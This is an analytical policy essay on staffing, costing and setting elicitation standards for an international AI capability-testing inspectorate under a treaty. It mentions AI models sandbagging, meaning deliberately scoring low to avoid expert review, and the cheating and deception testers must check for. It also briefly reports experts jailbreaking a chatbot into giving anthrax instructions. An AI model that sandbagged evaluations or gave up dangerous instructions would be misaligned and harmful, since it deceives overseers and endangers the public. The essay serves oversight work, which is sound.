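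The hardest part is judging whether any untried idea would make a large difference. An agent can't try a tool it has never seen, and its log will show many failures in a row and a flat curve. Before accepting that result, the inspectorate should show the log to a specialist who has not worked on the test and ask what is missing. If the specialist names something, the agent can build and test it, and the count of failed ideas goes back to zero.

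## Staff and money for an international inspectorate

Showing an agent's log to a specialist takes little time for one model, but an inspectorate would have to do this for every model it tests. It would also need people to check results, write new tasks and guard the test systems. The number of people depends mostly on how much testing human experts still do themselves.

### What existing organisations have

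The nearest comparisons for such an inspectorate are national AI institutes and the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites.

The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and is growing quickly. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the government has backed it with £360 million. This must be a total for several years, because spending it in a single year would mean over £3 million per employee.

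CAISI, its US counterpart, is much smaller. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives CAISI's latest appropriation as $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, adds half of a two-year government loan, for a total of about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. The think tank estimates that CAISI could run basic evaluations for $26 million a year but would need $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it.

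The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Outside observers think this is too few, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

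METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took about 140 working days, for one company and one risk domain.

Arms control bodies are larger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 848 safeguards staff in 2023. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million of regular operating funds to nuclear verification in 2026. The total is €223.7 million including work that still needs outside funding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites.

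| Organisation | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £360 million over several years |
| CAISI | — | About $15 million in fiscal year 2026 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Over 40 | — |
| IAEA, safeguards | 848 in 2023 | €171.4 million in 2026 |
| OPCW, verification | — | €33.2 million in 2026 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The AI bodies also do research and advise ministers, so only part of their staff is available for testing.

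### A simple cost model

The main costs of an inspectorate fit into one formula, in which a "test" means one model version in one risk domain:

annual cost = V × D × [(E + C) × w + T × p] + S

The values below are illustrative.

- **V, model versions a year:** 30. Evaluators tested about a dozen from Anthropic and OpenAI alone in 2026.
- **D, risk domains:** 3, namely cybersecurity, AI research and biology.
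- **E, expert days per test:** 20 or 120. Twenty days is a team of four for a week, and 120 is a team of six for four weeks. These durations roughly match AISI's 2024 estimates for partial and full expert red teaming.
- **C, days spent checking the results of a test:** 2.5 or 50.
- **w, cost of a working day:** $1,750. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, which is divided here by 200 working days.
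- **T, tokens per test:** 40 billion, from 80 tasks, ten attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt.
- **p, token price:** $1 or $10 per million.
- **S, supervision and security:** $3.3 million a year.

Testing 30 versions a year in three domains takes 90 tests. At 20 expert days each, the tests need 1,800 days, or nine people working 200 days a year. At 120 days each, they need 10,800 days, or 54 people, which is more than the EU safety unit seems to have and about half of AISI's technical staff.

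Two hundred days may be too optimistic. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350, which implies about 40 days on site each. AI inspectors would travel less, but they would have to write reports, attend training and keep up with new methods. If they could test models on only 100 days a year, the inspectorate would need 18 or 108 experts.

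The tokens for one test would cost $40,000 at $1 per million, or $400,000 at $10 per million, if every attempt used its whole budget. AISI's hacking runs had the same cap but cost an average of $10 each. At that average, 800 attempts would cost $8,000. Token prices also vary widely by model. AISI's estimates for attempts on its cyber ranges work out at about 1 cent per million tokens for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 85 cents for Anthropic's Opus models. Claude Mythos 5.2 would cost $40 per million if every token were output.

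Having one person supervise the tests at all times takes about 5.5 employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,600. Adding four security engineers brings the total to 9.5, slightly more than the nine experts in the low estimate. An inspectorate could need fewer staff if it ran its tests only in office hours, but long attempts can take days.

### Which cost dominates

The table applies the formula to five sets of assumptions, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. Each row changes only what the first column describes.

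| Assumptions | Experts | Tokens | Checking | Supervision and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 expert days, tokens at $1, AI scanners select what people check | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| As above, but people read every transcript | 3.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 18.0 |
| As in the first row, but 120 expert days | 18.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 26.2 |
| As in the first row, but tokens at $10 | 3.2 | 36.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 42.9 |
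| 120 expert days and tokens at $10 | 18.9 | 36.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 58.6 |

Expert time is the largest cost when tokens are cheap and the inspectorate wants thorough red teaming, but when tokens are expensive, they cost more than all the staff together, even with 54 experts. The inspectorate therefore can't settle its staffing until it knows which models it will test and what developers will charge. It could remove much of this uncertainty by negotiating free or discounted access, although that would give developers some control over how much it can test.

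The Institute for Progress assumes a much smaller share for computing: 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million budget. That would pay for about 140 tests of the size used here at $1 per million tokens, but only 14 at $10, which would cover fewer than half of the models in even one domain.

The formula also leaves out the work of writing test tasks. The Institute for Progress expects evaluations to last many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can move on to other work. That seems unlikely for tests of advanced models, given how quickly such models mastered RE-Bench.

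Suppose each task takes two days to write and check. Replacing 80 tasks in each of three domains once a year would take 480 days, or the work of 2.4 people. But if inspectors can't keep their tasks secret from developers, they may need a new set for each of the 90 tests. That would take 14,400 days, or the work of 72 people, and cost $25.2 million. Keeping tasks secret could save more money than replacing experts with agents. Agents could write some of the tasks, but experts would still have to check the answers.

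### Falling prices and growing budgets

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $400,000 today would cost about $31,000 in a year and $2,400 in two years.

An inspectorate would get only part of the benefit of falling model costs. Costs fall partly because newer, cheaper models can match the scores of older ones, but an inspectorate has to pay to run the model it is testing, even if a cheaper one gets the same score. The most capable models may remain expensive. Falling costs would help much more with its automated testing agent, since it could switch to any cheaper model that did the job equally well.

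Token budgets are also growing. AISI's larger cap is 20 times its usual one. If budgets grew that much while prices fell 13-fold, testing would cost about 50% more. Giving all 800 attempts in a test the 10 billion tokens that Epoch AI allows on MirrorCode would cost up to $8 million even at $1 per million tokens, so an inspectorate could afford such budgets only for a few tasks. Stopping early when results are already precise would save money, but mostly on short tests.

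Cheaper runs can also create more work for people. The 90 tests produce 72,000 transcripts a year. If AI scanners flag a tenth of them and a person spends 15 minutes on each flag, checking takes 225 working days, or about one person's work for a year. If token prices fall 13-fold and the inspectorate spends the savings on more attempts, it will have 936,000 transcripts and need almost 15 people to check them, more than the nine experts in the low estimate. Both staffing figures depend on people being able to trust the scanners enough to skip the other 90% of transcripts, which the scanners' record on tool failures doesn't justify.

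Making attempts longer instead would not add transcripts, but each would take more time to read. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators already have to read hundreds of pages of models' reasoning to find out why the models succeeded or failed. Reading all 72,000 transcripts at half an hour each would take 4,500 eight-hour days, or about 200 days each for 22 to 23 people. Half an hour is probably too little for a transcript from a 50-million-token attempt.

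### How far automation can reduce the staff

Automation lets a few people do more. The New York Times describes four AISI experts who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts and got it to give instructions for making anthrax. They were breaking the chatbot's safeguards rather than measuring its full capability, but typing that many prompts by hand would have been impractical.

The possible savings depend on how much expert work the agent replaces. If a test would otherwise take 20 expert days, replacing all the experts saves $3.2 million of the $10.5 million total. The inspectorate would still need about 11 people for checking, supervision and security. If 20 expert days with a good agent give the same result as 120 without one, the inspectorate needs 45 fewer experts and saves almost $16 million a year. This second saving is a much better argument for automation, but it depends on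 the elicitation gap, which nobody has measured under equal conditions.

The agent's own experiments would offset some of the savings. Suppose it tries 20 set-ups per test and makes 80 attempts with each, a tenth of the number in a full test. These trials would triple the total number of attempts and add $7.2 million a year at $1 per million tokens, over twice the cost of nine experts. Experts would need trial runs too, but fewer if they can recognise hopeless ideas in advance. A 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the extra cost to about $550,000, so the financial case for agents should improve quickly if the price of the models under test also falls.

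Nuclear inspections suggest that automation would not remove the need for staff. In 2023 the IAEA had 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities remotely, yet it needed 848 staff. A camera can record what happens at a reactor, but inspectors have to visit sites, maintain equipment and decide whether an anomaly matters. An AI inspectorate could need far fewer staff, though, because it would cover a few dozen models, while the IAEA covers over 1,300 locations.

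The evidence also supports assigning most of the experts to biology, where results are hardest to check. If each version needs 20 expert days in cybersecurity, 20 in AI research and 120 in biology, testing 30 versions takes 4,800 days, or 24 people. If the inspectorate instead spent 20 days on biology for every version and added the other 100 only for the six closest to a limit, it would need 2,400 days, or 12 people. This works only if the initial screening identifies the right six.

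### Permanent staff, experts on call and lent staff

These estimates are averages, but developers don't spread their releases evenly over the year. If five versions arrived in one month, even the 20-day standard would require 300 expert days in about 17 working days, which would take 18 experts, twice the average. At 120 days per test, it would take 108 experts. An inspectorate must therefore keep spare staff, make developers wait or bring in people from outside.

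A permanent corps is the most independent choice and can build experience with many companies' models, but it has difficulty keeping the skills it needs. OPCW inspectors can serve for at most seven years, and OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes continuing trouble in maintaining the right mix of specialities. In November 2024, OPCW's member states allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably improved its work. AI changes a lot in seven years, so some turnover would help an AI inspectorate keep up. But a fixed limit would also remove people who know how earlier models behaved and why earlier tests failed.

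A small core with experts on call costs less in quiet months. The EU AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to support its supervision. If 60 such experts each gave 20 days a year, they would supply 1,200 days, which is two-thirds of what the 20-day standard requires but only 11% of what the 120-day standard requires. Experts on call could therefore review logs and suggest missed ideas, but they could not do most of a thorough red team's work. Some may also consult for the companies they would examine.

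People on call also need preparation. The OPCW trains every year for a challenge inspection, its short-notice inspection for suspected violations, although no state has requested one since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997. By May 2025, however, about a quarter of member states had neither met nor promised to meet their obligation to give inspectors two-year visas. An AI inspectorate would similarly need access agreements, computer accounts and background checks in place before a developer announced a new model.

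The OPCW also relies on outside laboratories to analyse samples, and updates its list of approved laboratories after regular proficiency tests. An AI inspectorate could similarly qualify outside teams by testing them on password-locked models.

National institutes could also lend staff. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies. If each lent two people full time, they would supply 4,400 days, more than enough for the 20-day standard but only 41% of the 120-day standard. The smaller institutes might not have two suitable people to spare. The IAEA already uses similar help. According to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, its regular budget covers inspections, but it relies heavily on member states for money and help in kind to develop new capabilities.

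Staff lent by national institutes may have divided loyalties. Some of the countries with the strongest institutes also have the most to gain or lose from a test, and an official on loan may hesitate to report that a company from their own country has crossed a limit. The inspectorate could assign people only to foreign companies' models, but developers and their governments might object to being examined by a rival's officials. Teams of mixed nationality would reduce both problems but require more people.

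Paying for permanent staff is also a risk, because it leaves an inspectorate less to cut when money is short. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that states still owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of their assessed contributions for 2025. The IAEA's members also agreed to hold its 2026 budget at the previous year's level, despite expected price rises of 3.8%. Salaries and benefits take 74% of its regular operating budget, so it has little else to cut. An AI inspectorate in the same position would probably cut its spending on tokens first, and its tests would then understate what the models can do.

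A mix of permanent staff and specialists on loan seems best. Permanent staff should run the tests, check the results and secure the systems, because that work continues all year and requires independence. Specialists on loan could help during busy periods and in domains where the inspectorate can't recruit enough people, and a panel on call could look for ideas that the regular staff have missed.

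### Pay, clearances and biologists

More money wouldn't solve every recruitment problem. The OPCW's 2026 advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* estimates pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. International salaries are often tax-free, which narrows the gap with AISI but hardly changes the gap with the companies. At the OPCW's rate, with overheads in the same proportion as in the cost model, 54 experts would cost about $10 million instead of $19 million. The saving would be worthless if the recruits were worse at elicitation than a publicly available agent.

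Some people will take lower pay to do public service for a few years, as AISI's staff have. But they may own shares in the companies they inspect, or hope to work there next. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI and invested early in Anthropic, sold that stake after joining. An international inspectorate would need a rule requiring inspectors to sell such shares, which would make people with valuable holdings more expensive to recruit.

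Hiring can also be slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an office that had attracted good technical staff but had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit, although it had closed applications for the adviser's job the previous December. An inspectorate should therefore start recruiting long before an agreement takes effect.

The need for security clearances is one reason to borrow staff from national institutes. Detailed knowledge of how an attacker might build a weapon is often classified, and an international body can't grant access to a country's secrets. National institutes may already employ people with the right clearance. The Institute for Progress similarly expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations with other US agencies that have the expertise. But someone cleared by one government may not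 be able to share that knowledge with colleagues from another, so lent staff might have to design tests without fully explaining their reasoning to the rest of the inspectorate.

These limits matter most in biology. Even Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts to rate Claude Mythos 5.1. If each test took 120 days of specialist work, testing 30 model versions a year would take 3,600 days, or 18 full-time specialists. An inspectorate that could recruit only six could examine ten versions thoroughly, and its testing agents would have to choose which ten.

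## How much elicitation an agreement should require

Specialists can't examine every model, so an agreement has to specify how much effort testers must put into elicitation before the parties accept that a model is below a capability limit. Existing rules offer useful wording for this, but none specifies how much effort is enough.

### Existing rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, sets out the most detailed duty. The Code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

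Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Developers must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and test the model with tools and a scaffold similar to those its users will probably give it. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, but it doesn't name a method, token budget or score that would meet this requirement.

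It is a little more specific about resources, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also asks for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals. Outside evaluators should also get adequate time; SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmarks, which are useful when time, expertise or money is short but can't meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and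 argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because an average can hide very different behaviour. A score of 70% could mean that a model always solves the same 70% of tasks, or that it solves every task in 70% of attempts. Given five attempts at each task, the inconsistent model would solve 99.8% of them, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

Developers' own frameworks leave most of the decision to the developer. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, sensibly treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and says that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New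 York and the EU. Vague wording about elicitation in a company's policy can therefore end up in law.

### The international network's procedure

The guidance that NAAIMES published in July 2026 is more practical. NAAIMES tells evaluators to divide a benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

1. An exploratory set of about two to five items, which evaluators read closely to see how the model behaves.
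2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they try different prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, which they don't look at until tuning is over and use only for the reported score.

Evaluators should record every change they try, including those they discard, with their reason for trying it and its effect on the results. An inspector could use this record to see whether a developer stopped trying changes as soon as its scores approached a limit, although the developer could leave out trials it wanted to hide.

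The percentages are only a starting point, and NAAIMES notes that the number of items usually matters more. A benchmark of 200 tasks might provide 5 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final score. Liu and Han's calculations show that 45 tasks are too few for a reliable comparison, so an agreement should set a minimum number of tasks for the final score instead of a percentage.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) does not settle how much elicitation an agreement should require. It excludes agentic tests, red teaming, expert assessments and uplift trials, which provide most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't provide a way to judge when a score is close enough to a limit to cause concern.

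UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February the network listed as an open question which elicitation measures evaluators should prioritise when they lack the resources for all of them. France's evaluation institute has since suggested that evaluators ask which results would change a decision, start with light tests, and go deeper if those tests show a signal, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans to work on agents next. China is not a member, so an agreement that includes China would have to renegotiate the network's standards before adopting them.

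### What draft treaties say

Treaty proposals have mostly avoided the problem by limiting computing, which is easier to measure than capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with inspectors tracking AI chips and verifying their use. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I bars capabilities that may lead to superintelligence, but the draft implements this mainly by restricting large-scale training.

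The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its authors present as an illustration by people who are not experts in international law. None of these drafts seems to specify how much effort a capability test needs.

That omission is reasonable because inspectors can apply a computing rule before there is a finished model to test. But a computing cap does not limit how much a model can be improved after training. Some techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review exceeded a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on particular tasks. With a gain of 20, a model trained on a tenth of the permitted computing would perform such a task as well as an unelicited model trained on twice the limit. The parties would therefore still need capability tests to judge whether the cap was low enough.

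### Five ways to write the duty

A hypothetical model near a limit shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the limit is 60% on 400 held-out cybersecurity tasks, which gives a sampling error of about 5 points either way. Different testers would get these scores from the model:

| Tester | Score |
|---|---|
| Automated testing agent with a fixed budget | 47% |
| Novice with a public agent | 50% |
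| Developer, using the method it discloses | 52% |
| Evaluator using the best published method | 53% |
| Ten specialists with agents and fine-tuning, for three months | 66% |

The model can exceed the limit, but most of these testers wouldn't find out.

The agreement could require a fixed quantity of work, such as 200 hours by an automated testing agent and 50 million tokens per attempt. Rivals who distrust each other might like this requirement because they can check compliance from logs. But under it, the hypothetical model scores 47% and passes. The agent could also spend its 200 hours on small variations of one prompt and still meet the requirement. AISI found that a fixed token budget understates the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, so the required amounts would soon be out of date. A technical committee would need the power to raise them without amending the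 treaty.

An agreement could require **the best publicly known method**. This is close to the EU's "state of the art" and becomes stricter as research advances. Under this duty, the model scores 53% and passes, because the specialists' fine-tuning method isn't public. People would also argue about which method is best, since a scaffold that suits one model can do badly with another. The inspectorate could prevent some disputes by keeping an official list and requiring testers to try several methods from it. It might have to keep parts of the list secret. Canada's AI safety institute favours maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details about biological and cyber tests and about ways around safeguards.

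**Effort matched to a named adversary.** The EU Code requires developers to match the elicitation effort of misuse actors, but lets each developer describe those actors in its own risk scenarios. This requirement can mean little in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on this point because the framework listed techniques such as fine-tuning without linking them to what attackers could do.

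An agreement could describe the adversary more precisely. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft define one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If the agreement used that definition for elicitation, the hypothetical model would score 66% and exceed the limit, whereas it would score 50% and pass if the agreement specified a novice with a public agent.

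Matching the stronger adversary is expensive. Ten people working for three months would put in about 600 working days, which would cost $1.05 million at the daily rate in the earlier cost model, excluding tokens. An inspectorate could do this for only a few models. The duty also needs different wording for AI research, where the main concern is what a developer could do with its own model. Testers would have to match the developer's own researchers, who use far more computing than most tests allow.

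An agreement could add a safety margin to the measured score. The Code already requires a margin that accounts for under-elicitation, but doesn't specify its size. Suppose the agreement adds 5 points for sampling error and 15 for missed elicitation. The automated score of 47% becomes 67%, so the inspectorate can't clear the model. This is the right result, and it required only the least expensive test. But a model that could never exceed 50% might also score 47% on that test, and the inspectorate couldn't clear it either.

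The right size for the margin is uncertain. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation affected capability much more than differences between model versions. If that were still true, the margin would have to exceed the improvement from one version to the next. More recent comparisons of scaffolds suggest a smaller margin would be enough for ordinary software tasks, though probably not for long attacks on real networks.

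A margin that shrinks as testing becomes more thorough would give developers a reason to allow more elicitation. These values are illustrative:

| Testing that the developer allows | Margin for missed elicitation |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with prompts and scaffolds only | 15 points |
| Automated tests with fine-tuning as well | 10 points |
| Specialists working with agents and fine-tuning | 4 points |

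If specialists could get no more than 50% from a model, its total would be 50 + 5 + 4 = 59%, and it would pass. A developer confident that its model was below the limit would therefore want the most thorough test available. At first, the inspectorate would have few re-tests of older models to base these margins on.

Under one arrangement, the developer elicits the model's capabilities and the inspectorate checks the result. Suppose the developer reports a score of 52%, inspectors get 51% using the same method on new tasks, and the model passes. Because the inspectors reuse the developer's method, their check can't show whether the developer tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning the model as well might reveal a lack of effort.

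Under the EU Code, developers test their own models and must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They report how they elicited the model's abilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to check the quality of elicitation. If a broken tool spoiled 5% of the attempts, five random samples would include a spoiled attempt only 23% of the time. The EU's AI Office can ask for more samples, and an inspectorate should routinely do so.

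*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions. That would make the 52% less misleading, but the parties would still have to decide how to respond to it.

Only a safety margin or a test that matches the effort of a well-funded adversary would stop this model. The test is accurate but costs too much to run every time, while the margin costs little but also stops some models that are below the limit. An agreement could use the margin to decide which models need the expensive test.

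### Automated tests by default, or experts every time

The best argument for automated testing is that it can cover every model. Developers now improve models often, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that they can sometimes do so without a major new training run. An inspectorate that relied on red teams would have to skip many versions, and one of those could be the first to cross a limit. Automated tests are also easier to repeat. If a state disputes a result, another party can run the same agent on the same tasks, whereas a second red team might try different ideas and get a different result. An agreement between rivals also has to treat their companies equally, and with red teams each side would suspect that less determined experts had tested the other's models.

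Supporters of expert testing can reply that treating models identically doesn't necessarily treat them equally. NAAIMES acknowledges that a prompt badly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. AISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models may have had this problem, and repeating a test with the same flaw wouldn't correct it. The agreement could address part of this objection by holding the scoring and budget constant while letting the agent tune its methods to each model. NAAIMES similarly says that the way evaluators score answers should always be comparable, but the way they generate them may need to vary.

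The case for requiring experts is strongest where a computer can't check the answer. NAAIMES warns that automation can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score, rather than those they care about. In biology, evaluators might test whether a model can answer laboratory questions but not whether it can plan a whole project. Experts can also notice an approach the agent hasn't tried, as when hints from people helped ARTEMIS find flaws it had missed on the university network. They can protect developers from false alarms too, as when specialists found weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1 that its high test scores had not revealed.

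Expert judgements, however, can vary a lot, as they did among the three chemists who rated the same model. Requiring experts for every model would also spread them so thinly that each test might be shallow. Nobody has yet measured the elicitation gap that would justify the expense. These objections justify having several experts rate results independently and saving them for cases where their judgement could change the decision, but they don't justify leaving experts out of biology, where the automated alternative often measures something else.

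### A tiered rule

Some policies already have tiers. The EU Code allows light automated tests during a model's development and requires a full assessment before release. OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with expert-led "deep dives". The framework that received a 50% score commits its developer to in-depth tests whenever preliminary ones can't rule out a dangerous ability.

An agreement could combine these ideas with the safety margin:

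1. **Test every version automatically.** The agent uses the methods on the official list and the developer's disclosed method. Staff check for refusals, broken tools and cheating before accepting the score.
2. **Clear models that are far below the limit.** A model passes if its score, plus sampling error and the margin for missed elicitation, is still below the limit.
3. **Treat models that are clearly above the limit as above it.** This applies if the score is over the limit even after subtracting the sampling error. The developer can ask experts to check whether the result reflects a real ability.
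4. **Send everything in between to experts.** They work with agents, can fine-tune the model, and put in enough effort to match the named adversary.
5. **Apply a smaller margin to the experts' score.** If the result is still uncertain, the inspectorate treats the model as above the limit unless the developer pays for further testing that settles the question.
6. **Send some cleared models to experts anyway.** The inspectorate chooses them at random and doesn't tell developers in advance.

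With a limit of 60% and a total margin of 20 points, models with automated scores from 40% to 65% would go to experts for testing. The hypothetical model, at 47%, would be among them, and the experts would find that it can reach 66%.

The burden of proof in step 5 has a precedent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI made the announcement without waiting for proof that it had.

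Without random checks, the rule would depend on the automated test. A model that sandbags could score 35% and never reach the experts, and a developer might aim for a score just low enough to avoid them. Suppose the inspectorate clears 20 models and 4 of them can exceed the limit. If experts tested 5 of the 20 at random, they would have about a 72% chance of testing at least one of those 4. If they found that one could exceed the limit, the inspectorate would know that its margin was too small or its agent too weak, and could re-examine the others.

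In biology, the parties should send more models to experts. They could still use automated scores to clear models that fail even basic tasks. But experts should examine any model that can help plan a complete experiment, whatever its score on questions with fixed answers.

### Retesting when methods improve

Clearance can't be permanent, because a better scaffold or a larger token budget can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. The EU Code requires developers to update their reports when evaluation methods improve materially, or when a model gets new tools or more compute per task. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities haven't changed. The developer initially decides whether an improvement is material, and has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. Under an international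 agreement, the inspectorate should make that decision.

The inspectorate wouldn't have to retest every model when a new method appeared. It could try the method on a few reference models, add the largest improvement to each cleared model's old score, and retest only those that would no longer pass. Suppose the largest improvement is 12 points. A model that originally scored 20% would have an estimated total of 20 + 12 + 5 + 15 = 52% and stay cleared. A model that scored 38% would have a total of 70% and need a new test. This could miss a model that benefited unusually strongly from the new method, so the inspectorate should also retest a few others at random.

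Retesting requires access to old models, which developers often retire. The agreement should require developers to keep a copy of each model for as long as anyone could still be using it. NAAIMES also recommends keeping full logs with the model version, code and settings, because later evaluators may not be able to interpret or reproduce the results without them.

The parties would have to decide what a worse result means legally. If it counted as a past violation, developers and their governments would have a strong reason to oppose every new elicitation method. It would be fairer to treat the original clearance as valid and give the developer a short deadline to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The EU Code lists similar measures for models whose risks are no longer acceptable.

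A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* says that developers should do elicitation testing before releasing weights, since they will have no control afterwards. The margin for these models has to cover the elicitation methods that people may invent for as long as copies exist. An agreement could require a larger margin before weights are released, and require expert red-teaming of every open-weight model near the frontier, even if its automated score is low.
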